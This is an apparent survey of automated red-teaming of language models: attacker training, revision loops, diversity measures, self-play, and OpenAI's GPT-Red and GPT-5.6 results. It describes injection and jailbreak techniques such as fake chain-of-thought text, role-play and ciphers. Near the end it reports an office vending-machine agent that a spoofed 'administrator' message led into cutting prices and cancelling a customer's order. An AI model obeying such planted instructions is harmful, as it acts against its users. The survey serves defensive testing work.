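Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained a small attacker model to elicit toxic text from GPT-2-xl, an early model that continues whatever text it receives. Less than 1% of GPT-2-xl's unprompted sentences were toxic, compared with 31% of its continuations of the attacker's prompts. The prompts were mostly unfinished, slightly garbled sentences about women, gay people or the police. The researchers describe the prompts as "relatively benign compared to the completions", which also covered more topics.

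The 31% would have been lower with a stricter threshold, because the team counted a text as toxic if the classifier gave it a probability of only 0.1 or more. The remark about mild prompts is based on ten randomly chosen examples, not on scores for the prompts. GPT-2-xl also had no safety training. Still, the finding fits the earlier experiments on DeepMind's chatbot, where machine-written questions were about as difficult as human ones, although far fewer of them were offensive.

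Another reason to expect mild prompts to do well against safety-trained models is that open hostility is easy to recognise. Of the harms Deniz and colleagues tested, hate and harassment was one of the easiest for models to handle, with an average failure rate of about 8%. Requests about computer attacks, which can be polite, had the highest rate, at about 22%. The researchers conclude that current safety training handles surface toxicity well but technical requests less well.

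Their privacy tests support the same conclusion. The team placed invented personal details in medical and legal documents, then tried to extract them with six kinds of request. Models repeated protected details 93.9% of the time on average when the prompt asked for a paraphrase of the document, but 14.9% of the time when it asked for the details through a database that the model was supposed to guard. For GPT-5, the rates were 93.4% and zero. No toxicity check on the prompts would have flagged the paraphrase requests as dangerous.

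Part of that contrast may come from the design of the tests. The database prompts include an explicit instruction to protect personal data, which probably helps the model to refuse. In the paraphrase tests, the user supplies the document containing the details, so it is debatable whether repeating them does any harm. OpenAI's filter for translated content was meant to exclude similar cases. The paraphrase would be a leak if it went to someone who had no right to the original, but the prompt would have to specify such a recipient.

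The word "aggressive" is confusing because it can mean either hostile in tone or likely to elicit harmful output. A prompt full of abuse may get an immediate refusal, while a polite request to "make this message a bit more pointed" may produce a cruel message after two or three repetitions. Reports are clearer if they call the first kind of prompt hostile and the second effective, and measure hostility and effectiveness separately.

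The words in a successful prompt only partly show why it works. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of making new prompts from a public dataset. The first draws five random words from the prompts that most often led to toxic output. The second draws five words from explanations that identify which words were responsible for the toxicity. Toxicity in the output was 2.3% with the first method and 3.0% with the second, against 0.6% for the original dataset. This small difference favours using words identified as causes of toxic output over words drawn at random from the prompts that produced it.

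Scoring prompts is still useful because it lets testers report results separately for mild and hostile prompts, so readers can see whether a model is reacting to the request or only to its tone. The score also helps testers interpret the answer. If a user types abuse about a colleague and asks for a summary, the summary may repeat the abuse, and a classifier that sees only the answer could count this as a failure.

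### When the toxicity classifier is wrong

Classifiers can also misjudge plain text. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), an automated attacker asked Llama 2 how to find out whether a cat was a good friend. The model replied politely that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier gave the reply a toxicity probability of 0.9871. None of the study's human participants got an answer that scored above 0.5, which the researchers took as a sign of the strength of automatic red-teaming. Given the cat example, another possible explanation is that the attacker may have partly learned to find the classifier's mistakes, which people trying to provoke toxic answers had no reason to look for.

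Casper and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to make GPT-3 state falsehoods. They had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither, and trained a classifier on the labels. They added the third label after seeing that many of GPT-3's statements were neither clearly true nor clearly false. The attacker trained with this classifier wrote prompts about American politics, and GPT-3's answers appeared to touch on common subjects of misinformation. For comparison, the team trained another attacker with a classifier built from an existing dataset of true and false claims. This classifier had no label for text that makes no factual claim, and the attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably labelled false.

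In both studies, reading the highest-scoring examples was enough to reveal the problem. Those examples are the most likely to show an attacker exploiting a classifier, and a person can read them in a few minutes.

Even an accurate toxicity score would not measure harm in general. For example, a courteous email that spreads a false rumour about a colleague contains no offensive language. Deniz and colleagues found signs of this mismatch in an older safety ranking that averaged nine tests. Seven checked whether models refused harmful requests, and two checked whether classifiers flagged the models' output. The researchers compared each group with their own ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The refusal tests agreed fairly well with their ranking (0.670), but the result for the classifier tests was too close to zero to show any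 relation (−0.121). Averaging all nine tests hid the refusal tests' agreement, giving a tau of −0.016.

### Harmless controls and human audits

Harmful prompts alone cannot distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything, so testers add harmless controls. *RvB* generates three harmless prompts for every harmful one, and *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) builds harmful and harmless tasks from separate instructions. A control is more informative the more closely it resembles the harmful prompt, because a model that responds differently to the two must have detected the harm.

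Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, built their test set around matched pairs of this kind. They study assistants that use outside tools, and a tool that behaves well in trial use but turns harmful when the assistant's final command has a particular combination of settings. Their red-blue procedure goes as follows:

1. The team summarises an existing task, including the tools available, what the task involves and which safety rules apply.
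2. The red side chooses a tool to compromise, a type of attack and a hidden trigger, and writes the final command that would set it off.
3. It also writes a control with the same goal and the same outward appearance, but with the missing review, audit or safe setting restored.
4. The blue side tries out the tool three times and records what it observes. It never sees the trigger or the label.
5. Two people review each pair independently before it enters the test set.

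The blue role here is that of an investigator whose notes become part of the test. The controls affect the scoring too. If A is the percentage of harmful commands that a defender accepts and N the percentage of harmless ones it rejects, its score is

G = max(0, 100 − 2A − 1.5N)

A defender that rejects everything has an N of 100 and scores zero, and one that accepts everything also scores zero. Without harmless controls, the first defender would have looked perfect. The weights reflect a judgment that accepting a harmful command is worse than rejecting a harmless one, and other testers might set them differently.

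The human review covered 1,753 pairs. Both auditors kept 1,496 and both rejected 164, which leaves 93 on which they disagreed. At least one auditor thus objected to nearly 15% of the first drafts, a useful indication of how much a purely automatic procedure can let through. The team rewrote flagged pairs, had them reviewed again, and left out any that remained in dispute. The auditors also answered four more specific questions about each pair:

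| Question | Agreement between auditors |
|---|---|
| Is the pair of tools reasonable for the task? | 98.0% |
| Is the harmful version a valid compromise? | 93.2% |
| Is the label correct? | 92.5% |
| Is the difference minimal, with nothing to give the answer away? | 87.8% |

Agreement was lowest on giveaways, which are hard for a person to spot. In one published pair, for example, the harmful version has the assistant export a search tool's results with cross-checking switched off. The harmless version keeps cross-checking on but also leaves out the export, so a defender that objected to every export would get the pair right without noticing the missing safeguard. The harmless tasks in *AgentSafeEvo* carry a similar risk because they always keep the original tool descriptions, while the harmful ones may change them.

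Testers can check whether surface features give away the harmful cases by training a simple classifier on those features alone, such as length, individual words or the presence of one setting. If the classifier can separate the harmful cases from their controls, a defender can probably do the same without recognising any harm.

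## Revising prompts over several rounds

An attacker can rewrite a prompt that the reviewer rejected, or one that passed review but got only a refusal. Unlike training, revision doesn't change the attacker model's weights.

### The revision loop

In outline, the loop works like this, with K as the most versions the tester allows for each seed:

```
for each seed:
    prompt = attacker's first proposal
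    repeat up to K times:
        check the prompt against the seed
        if the reviewer rejects it:
            feedback = the reviewer's reason
        else:
            answer = the target model's reply
            if the judge finds the answer harmful:
                save the prompt and answer, and stop
            feedback = the judge's score or reason, or the answer itself
        prompt = attacker's rewrite, using the feedback
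```

The precedent for this loop is PAIR (2023), in which one language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's score, and tries again, often succeeding within twenty attempts. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts into a grid of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of attack. Prompts from two public collections filled 11% to 13% of the grid's 154 cells, depending on the target model. Rewriting the prompts with PAIR raised this to between 32% and 37%.

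### What the attacker learns from each attempt

If the target model answers a request for an insulting message with a mild complaint, a reviewer might explain that the prompt never says the message should hurt. If that explanation is right, it gives the attacker something specific to change. A numerical score, such as 0.3 out of 1, is quicker to produce and makes it easy to rank many versions, but the attacker has to guess what lowered it. The full answer shows how far the target complied and where it fell short, but the attacker has to interpret it without help.

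Poor feedback can mislead the whole search. *D-Judge* (2026) uses this as a defence by rewriting the target model's answers so that they keep their meaning but look more harmful to the attacker's judge. The attacker then builds on prompts that have made no real progress. A tester whose judge makes similar errors by accident could mistake the failed search for evidence that the target is safe.

Four recent designs use feedback differently. *AutoRed* sends low-scoring prompts back to the attacker. *GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for stalled revision. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) evolves a population of prompts, using a toxicity score to select which ones to keep. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) has a coding agent rewrite the program that generates the attacks.

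| Design | What changes between rounds | Feedback | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoRed* | One prompt | A predicted score from 0 to 6 | At a score of 5 or 6, or after three rounds in the main test |
| Zhang and colleagues | The scenario around a request | Comments on the target's answer, adjusted when versions stop changing | At the first success |
| Shelar and Desell | A population of prompts | The toxicity of one reply to each prompt | After 50 generations |
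| Gautam and colleagues | The attack program | A combined score, judges' reasons and sample replies | After 36 or 150 cycles |

### Rescuing rejected candidates

In *AutoRed*, whose attacker writes as a described user, the researchers sent a small batch of prompts to six small open models and gave each prompt a point for every harmful answer. They then trained a verifier to predict this score from the prompt alone, so it could review large batches without querying any target model. Prompts with a predicted score of 6 went into a "Hard" set of 820, and those with a 5 went into a "Medium" set of 6,342. The Hard prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time against GPT-4o and 43.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was among the six models used for scoring.

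To see what rewriting contributed, the team had two attacker models revise 50,000 prompts that had scored zero. In the first round, Mistral Large raised 618 of them (1.2%) to a 5 or 6, and the smaller Mistral 7B raised 1,628 (3.3%). After three rounds, the totals were 3.7% and 8.6%. The prompts raised to a 5 or 6 drew harmful answers from GPT-4o about 60% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for their originals. Much of that difference follows from the selection, because every original had scored zero and every revised version counted here had scored at least 5. The result shows that prompts the verifier scores higher also draw harmful answers from GPT-4o more often, but it doesn't show that rewriting works better than writing new prompts.

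In a hypothetical batch with a higher rescue rate, chosen to make the arithmetic easier to follow, the attacker writes 1,000 candidates and the reviewer accepts 40% without revision. Each of two revisions then rescues 30% of the candidates not yet accepted.

| Stage | Prompts reviewed | Accepted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| After one revision | 600 | 180 | 580 |
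| After two revisions | 420 | 126 | 706 |

The remaining 294 never pass. If each round of revision rescued only 3%, closer to *AutoRed*'s rate for its least promising prompts, the total would be 435.

The reviewer's preferences bias the 706 accepted prompts, so they are not a fair sample of the original 1,000. Suppose half of the candidates ask for the insulting message bluntly and half lead up to it with a story. The reviewer prefers stories and at first accepts 300 of them, but only 100 of the blunt requests. The attacker adapts, and every rejected blunt request that it later gets accepted has been rewritten as a story. After two revisions, the accepted set holds 606 stories and 100 blunt requests, so the share of stories has risen from 50% to 86%. A test built from this set will reveal little about how the target model handles blunt requests.

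*AutoRed* may be skewed in a similar way. Half of its Hard prompts came from users with advanced skills and only 57 of the 820 from beginners, though the descriptions it started with could explain some of this. Its verifier also learned to favour prompts that the six small models handled badly. The 81.8% success rate therefore applies to prompts chosen because they seemed likely to succeed, and the rate for everything such users might ask would be lower.

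The reviewer's errors enter the set in the same way. When the researchers asked models whether the Hard prompts might lead to unsafe answers, GPT-4o flagged 70% and Llama 3 70B only 16%. The researchers conclude that the prompts' harmful intent is well hidden. Some of the prompts may also be harmless, especially since the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers both in training the verifier and in measuring the final success rates. Keeping the rejected prompts, and reporting results separately for first drafts and those accepted after revision, would help readers see how much the review changed the set.

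### Noticing when revision has stalled

An attacker that follows feedback closely can end up making ever smaller changes to an idea that will never work. Zhang and colleagues try to detect this. In their system, the attacker model turns a safety guideline into a harmful request, builds a scenario around it, and comments on the target's answer. An extra role, the Optimizer, then measures how much the attacker's output changes from round to round:

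gₜ = ‖Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁‖

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

Here Rₜ is the attacker's output in round t, gₜ is its distance from the previous output, and mₜ is a running average of these distances, in which β₁ sets the weight of past values. If β₁ is 0.5 and the average is 0.8, changes of 0.2 and 0.1 lower it to 0.5 and then 0.3. When the changes become unusually small or large compared with those in an early stretch of normal rounds, the Optimizer adjusts the feedback, for example by adding an instruction to change approach decisively.

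The team had eight models attack one another and themselves. In tests on misinformation, 56 of the 64 pairings needed more than one round on average, so stopping after one round would have made most targets look safer than they were. In a case study, the successful prompts gradually replaced plain words such as "rumor" with subtler phrasing, which suggests that the targets were reacting partly to vocabulary.

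The number of rounds depends heavily on the attacker. GPT-4 needed an average of 2.9 rounds and Vicuna needed 6.7. Vicuna was also the worst at recognising a successful attack. It judged 67.5% of 40 labelled answers correctly, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4. Because the attacker also evaluates the answers, it runs extra rounds when it misses a success and stops too early when it mistakes a failure for one. Llama 2 sometimes refused to give feedback, which prolonged its attacks. The published figures for GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets are identical for seven of the eight attackers, which looks like a copying error.

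The evidence for the stall detector is thin and comes mainly from one case, in which Gemini failed to jailbreak itself within ten rounds without the Optimizer and succeeded with it. The detector can also miss a stall, because an attacker that rewords the same failed story each round will appear to be making progress.

### Selection without explanations

Shelar and Desell's method doesn't tell the attacker why a prompt scored well or badly. They started with 100 harmful questions and used Llama 3.1 8B both to rewrite them and to answer them. Google's Perspective API, a public moderation service, scored each reply for toxicity. Prompts whose replies scored at least 70% as high as the best so far formed an elite group. They produced each new generation by rewriting or combining elite and lower-scoring prompts in twelve ways, such as swapping a word for its opposite, translating the text into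 Hindi and back, or merging two prompts.

With all twelve methods, the average rewrite drew a less toxic reply than its parent, by 0.06 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Progress came from keeping the few rewrites that did better. Small changes were the most dependable. Swapping in an opposite word put 6.3% of attempts into the elite, while 4.8% produced refusals or malformed questions. Showing the attacker the ten most toxic prompts and asking for another put 8.3% into the elite, but 44% produced refusals or malformed questions. Blind changes like these are unlikely to help a tester who can make only a few rewrites per prompt, but they may work well for someone who can run thousands.

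The researchers then tried 437 elite prompts on six other models. Average toxicity was 0.342 on Llama 3.1. It was 30% lower on Qwen 2.5, 54% lower on Llama 3.2 3B, and 39% to 45% lower on the other four. The result for Llama 3.2 3B conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the prompts transferred best within the Llama family. Toxicity was so low on that model largely because it refused or gave an invalid response to 44% of the prompts.

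Part of the drop may be due to chance. The system tests each prompt once and keeps the highest scorers, so some prompts were kept because of one unusually toxic reply and would probably score lower if tested again on Llama 3.1 itself. The "elite" prompts drew the most toxic replies the search could find, but those replies were not extreme abuse. The highest recorded score was 0.60, and most elite prompts scored below 0.35.

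### Revising the attack program

The other designs improve prompts within a procedure that people wrote. Gautam and colleagues let the procedure change too. Their coding agent, Claude Code, edits a single Python file that determines how the attacks are written and which target receives them. The file runs for five minutes, three judge models from different companies vote on the answers, and the agent receives a score:

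S = 0.6a + 0.1(d + n + c + t)

where a is the attack success rate, d the variety of the prompts, n the share that differ from those of the last three cycles, c the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and t the share of target models with at least one. The agent also sees the judges' reasons and sample replies. It writes down a hypothesis about what helped or hurt, makes a new edit, and keeps it only if the score rises.

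To see whether the freedom to rewrite the program mattered, the team ran the agent for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules:

| What the agent could change | Average success rate in the later cycles |
|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% |
| Settings, plus new attack templates | 64% |
| Any part of the program | 79% |

New templates helped, but each one produced novel prompts for only a cycle or two before they began to resemble earlier ones. The agent with full access also wrote code that combined techniques and chose an approach to suit the kind of harm. The comparison covers only one target, so the size of the advantage could differ for other targets.

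For the main test, the agent practised against four moderately defended models, and the researchers kept the 200 most severe successes as a fixed set of prompts. These prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time on average against five models outside the practice group, 17 percentage points more than the strongest of eight existing prompt sets. Much of the gain comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model from the same family as two of the practice models, where the new prompts succeeded 88% of the time and the strongest existing set 37%. On the other four models, the new prompts averaged 28.0% and the existing set 19.5%. On GPT-5.2, the new prompts succeeded only 3% of the time, while a second set, developed against stronger models, succeeded 8.5% of the time.

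Together, the two runs cost $116 and took about 15 hours. At that price, a developer could repeat the search whenever a model changes, instead of relying on prompts developed for an earlier model.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

Every design that rewards success risks mode collapse, the narrowing that Perez and colleagues saw in 2022. The cause is the usual training objective, which is to maximise the average score. If an attacker can write three prompts that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, this objective will lead it to write only the first. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) changes the objective so that the attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to its score. It would then write the three prompts 45%, 40% and 15% of the time.

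Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing as it happened. The study trained an attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, for success alone while a defender trained against it, and repeated the experiment three times. The measure is

ADR = Σ d(trained) / Σ d(untrained)

where d is the average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same request, summed over 25 requests. A value of 1 means that the attacker is as varied as before training. By the end, ADR had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63, while success on the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of early successes to 63% of late ones.

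Some of the narrowing may come from the attacks growing longer, because the measure rates longer texts as more alike. Comparing attacks of similar length gave values of 0.68 to 0.72. Tava also decided to end the runs after seeing that variety had dropped, and without a comparison run, it is unclear which part of the training caused the drop. Still, all three runs had similar results, and the loss of variety is large enough to matter.

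Prompts can also vary in wording while covering few subjects. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *RedTopic* that one trained attacker wrote mostly about hackers, and another, which had earned rewards for varied wording, wrote mostly about assassins. Existing methods with higher success rates covered fewer topics. The researchers added a reward for changing the topic and combined it with the toxicity score using a harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which, like the product in *CHASE*, stays low if either part is low. By their own measure, the attacker then produced prompts with about 50% more topical variety in the same number of attempts.

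When Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity reward to their general-purpose attacker, it succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals but more often on new ones, and its successful prompts were more varied. With other settings, the same reward made training collapse, and they could not explain why. *CoFiBreak* (2026) uses two diversity rewards, one coarse and one fine, because a single measure can miss some kinds of repetition. According to *GPT-Red*, OpenAI wants variety from its attacker so that a developer can keep training a model against one versatile attacker instead of building many specialised ones.

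Another remedy is to divide the work among several attackers. Wang and colleagues train four, each responsible for some of the styles in their grid of harms and attack styles. During training, an attacker receives a harm and a style, and earns a reward only if its prompt produces that harm in that style. The system periodically reassigns the styles according to which ones each attacker writes most. The method filled 96% to 98% of the grid on three target models. The best competing method, which also trains for variety but without the grid, filled 74% to 80%, and an attacker trained only for toxicity filled 58% to 68%.

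The grid favours the method that trained on it, although the method kept its lead when a different model relabelled the styles. Coverage here counts a cell as filled even if the reply was barely toxic, whereas Hu and colleagues require a minimum success rate. The method's average toxicity score per cell was 0.66 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.52 for the best rival, so its wider coverage did not come from weak attacks. The number of attackers mattered less than the grid itself. On Gemma 2 9B, two attackers filled 96% of the grid and eight filled 98%.

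Varied seeds are a simpler remedy because they require no change to the training. The Hard prompts in *AutoRed* scored 0.83 on a scale where higher means less alike, while five methods that rework listed requests scored between 0.29 and 0.67. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), prompts written from the perspective of everyday users were more varied than the baseline's but succeeded less often. A tester who discards them for that reason would leave out the perspective of the people most likely to use the product.

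An agent can come to rely on a few techniques even when its score rewards variety. When Gautam and colleagues ran their agent against two strongly defended models, two techniques eventually accounted for 97% of its successes, although up to 40% of the score came from variety, novelty and breadth. Testers should therefore count the distinct techniques and topics among the successes instead of relying on the diversity score alone.

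### When revision makes prompts less realistic

Revising prompts to make them more effective tends to make them stranger once the natural versions stop working. Against moderately defended models, 90% of the successes Gautam and colleagues recorded used role-play, hypothetical framings or misleading examples. Against strongly defended models, the dominant techniques were a cipher and a long series of harmless examples placed before the request. A determined attacker might use either technique, but someone angry at a colleague would not. Such results reveal a weakness worth fixing, but they are little help in estimating how often ordinary use will lead to harm.

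Revision can also change a prompt's meaning. Shelar and Desell give an example in which a question about how to avoid manipulation in a business deal becomes a question about how to manipulate others. Another rewrite of the same question adds so many conditions that it seems unlikely anyone would type it. Their score measures only the toxicity of the reply, so the search doesn't penalise either change.

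Checking each version against the seed, rather than against the previous version, prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed. *CoP* (2025) restarts the whole process when a rewrite moves too far from the original request. *SEMA* (2026) lowers the attacker's reward when the target's final answer no longer matches the intent of the original request. Both methods protect the intent, but a prompt that keeps its intent can still sound unnatural.

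Ding and colleagues address realism more directly. Their attacker starts from a snippet of real text, such as a Reddit post, and earns a reward when the target's answer stays close to the snippet's subject. A further reward discourages gibberish, which attackers can start to produce when trained for a high score. Removing the reward for staying on the subject raised the success rate but reduced the variety of topics. Closeness to a real post only roughly measures realism, and asking people which prompts they could imagine receiving would be a better test.

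Unrealistic prompts can still be useful to human testers. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a small study, people using an automated rewriting tool found that its less realistic suggestions gave them ideas they would not have had themselves, and they developed these ideas into successful attacks. A strange prompt that makes a poor test case may still be a good starting point, so a tester can keep it in a separate file.

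### Choosing a stopping point

The simplest rule is to stop revising a prompt the first time it succeeds, but one success may be a fluke. When Gautam and colleagues sent successful prompts again, about 29% succeeded again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, because the models' replies vary between attempts. Sending a successful prompt several more times before stopping would separate dependable attacks from lucky ones. Lucky attacks still count as failures of the target, but they are harder for a developer to reproduce and fix.

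The tester needs to limit the number of rounds in case no version succeeds. *CoP* stops when the judge's score passes a threshold or the attacker reaches a maximum number of rounds. More rounds do not always help. *JPS* (2025) attacks models that accept images by revising a picture and a text in turn. Its results generally improved over the first few rounds, but on one model, Qwen2-VL, they got worse after the first. The researchers suspect that the attack had become too closely fitted to certain examples.

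The best number of rounds may also depend on whether the tester wants success or variety. In two of the three runs that Tava describes, the attacks first became more varied, peaking at 1.4 and 1.7 times their original spread, and then narrowed, while success kept rising overall. A tester who wants the strongest possible attack therefore has reason to continue, while one who wants a broad set of test prompts should save versions from the early rounds.

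Another reason to stop revising is that writing new prompts may add more usable ones. In the invented batch, two rounds of revision took 1,020 rewrites and added 306 prompts, while 1,020 new candidates, accepted at the original 40%, would have added 408. In such a case, revision is worthwhile only if rewrites take less effort than new prompts or recover cases that new prompts rarely cover. Hu and colleagues' result also supports writing new prompts, since their attacker beat PAIR by writing many prompts at once and revising none.

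A tester can reasonably choose a limit on rounds by trying several limits on a separate group of seeds and counting the new, suitable and clearly different failures that each extra round produces. The limit is reached when a round yields fewer of these than the same effort spent on fresh candidates. The tester should fix the limit before the real test begins and use it for every target model, because a model tested for twenty rounds will look weaker than one tested for five. If a seed reaches the limit without success, the tester should record it as "no success within K rounds" and state K.

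## Training the attacker and defender against each other

If only the attacker learns, the target model stays the same, so a prompt that has worked once can keep working. Suppose instead that the target also learns, and the attacker finds that it will write the insulting message when the user calls it a speech for a leaving party. The target, now the defender, trains on that prompt and begins to refuse it. The party speech framing no longer works, so the attacker has to find another approach, which the defender then trains on.

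The attacker and defender usually both learn through reinforcement learning. A model produces an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this self-play when the attacker and defender learn at the same time by competing, though some use the term only for a single model that plays both roles.

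A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks learns to resist the patterns in that collection, but *GPT-Red* warns that it can remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Self-play keeps supplying new attacks. However, if the defender forgets how to resist old attacks while learning to resist new ones, training can cycle through the same attacks again. Researchers therefore test later versions of each side against earlier versions of the other.

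MART (2023) was an early attempt to make a model safer through several rounds of automatic red-teaming. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Variety had been a persistent problem, and OpenAI wrote in an earlier post on red-teaming that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work.

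### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, is the largest published example of self-play for safety. OpenAI trained it mostly on prompt injection and lists jailbreaks that seek harmful content among the areas where it has had less training. Training started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and took about as much computing power as reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

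To get enough realistic situations, OpenAI took tasks on which it already trained its models, such as web research, email and coding, and let the attacker tamper with one part of each. *GPT-Red* describes a round of self-play in seven steps:

1. The system picks a task and a defender.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may plant something, usually the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete a folder.
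3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the practice attempts do not count.
4. An attack that fails the validity checks earns zero.
5. The system plants the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Each side receives its own reward.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The third step resembles the revision loop in earlier designs, but here the attacker also gets better at revising. The attacker receives comments from judge models, sometimes the defender's whole response, and often the probability the defender assigned to each word. It can also write short programs that try many variants at once. An outsider attacking a commercial product would usually get much less information.

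OpenAI tested whether practice helps an attacker that had not yet had this training. Attempts that built on one another succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite when their attacker beat PAIR by writing many prompts at once. The difference may come from how the attackers revise, since OpenAI's can edit files and run programs while PAIR rewrites one prompt at a time.

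The attacker and defender do not always have opposite rewards. In most injection tasks, the attacker earns its reward if a valid attack reaches its goal, while the defender must ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. If the defender notices the trick but abandons the user's email, both sides fail. For jailbreaks, a scoring guide measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful possible one. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender to lower it.

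### Why GPT-Red faces many defenders

In OpenAI's early runs with a single defender, attackers often suffered mode collapse. If one trick beats the only opponent, training does little to push the attacker toward others. Tava's experiments fit this explanation, since one attacker trained against one defender and its attacks lost much of their variety.

OpenAI's remedy was to use many defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its weakness. To test whether the attacker did this, the team trained it against nine defenders with fixed weights, then took the attacks that worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its opponents.

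Training the defenders also helps. Attackers trained against fixed defenders did well against those defenders but worse against unfamiliar ones, and they were more prone to mode collapse. In self-play, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current method, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the two sides were not just cycling through the same attacks and defenses.

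The attacks also became more elaborate. Early in training, the attacker mostly told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the planted text for its own thoughts. OpenAI calls this a fake chain-of-thought attack.

The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied comes mostly from researchers reading them. A numerical measure like Tava's, taken before and after training, would show how much of the original variety remains.

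### GPT-Red compared with people and with GPT-5.5

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a 2025 competition in which people tried to plant instructions in material read by AI agents. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. It found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red*.

Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from practicing on the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on GPT-5.1 first. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of practice attempts, so its training helped as well. GPT-Red also tended to make more attempts when it could.

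The researchers caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not. The competition supplied the scenarios and goals, so it could not test this ability, which accounts for much of a human tester's value.

Two further tests used working agents. In the first, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to get a coding assistant to leak data in ten tasks. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones. In the second, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. Its message included false details that made it appear to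 come from a trusted administrator. This is a single case, but it shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as working too well to release. Withholding GPT-Red keeps it away from criminals, but also prevents outside researchers from repeating its comparison with people.

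### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, then had it generate prompt injections and mixed these into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. The two models did not compete live. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in the same way to train several previous models.

For one set of tests, the team ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for the test. It also withheld some collections of tasks and the whole field of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with many tools. *GPT-Red* and OpenAI's announcement give these results:

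| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, task collections and agentic coding | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks written by people for the competition | Resisted all, after a correction to one grading error |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
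| GPT-Red's direct injections, typed into the chat | Failed on 0.05% |

The first row looks worse than the others partly because OpenAI selected many of those attacks for their strength. It is also the most useful row for judging how well the training generalizes to unfamiliar cases. On the hardest of these tests, nearly half of the attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6.

The under-4% figure is not directly comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, because the first is an average over attempts and the second is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack. OpenAI adds that the 4% overstates the danger from real attackers, since the test left out the safeguards used around the model in a product.

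The attacker in most of these tests was GPT-Red, whose style of attack GPT-5.6 had been trained against. The human attacks were a more independent test but an easy one to pass, since people had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios even against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its training against GPT-Red, so the table cannot show how much the self-play contributed.

A smaller experiment answers that last question better. OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could practise on the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant to direct injections they had not seen in training.

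### What later reports add

On August 3, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6's system card, which reports the model's safety tests. The update repeats the 0.05% failure rate for direct attacks but gives higher rates for attacks that reach an agent through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent has to read that content to do its job, and anyone may have written it.

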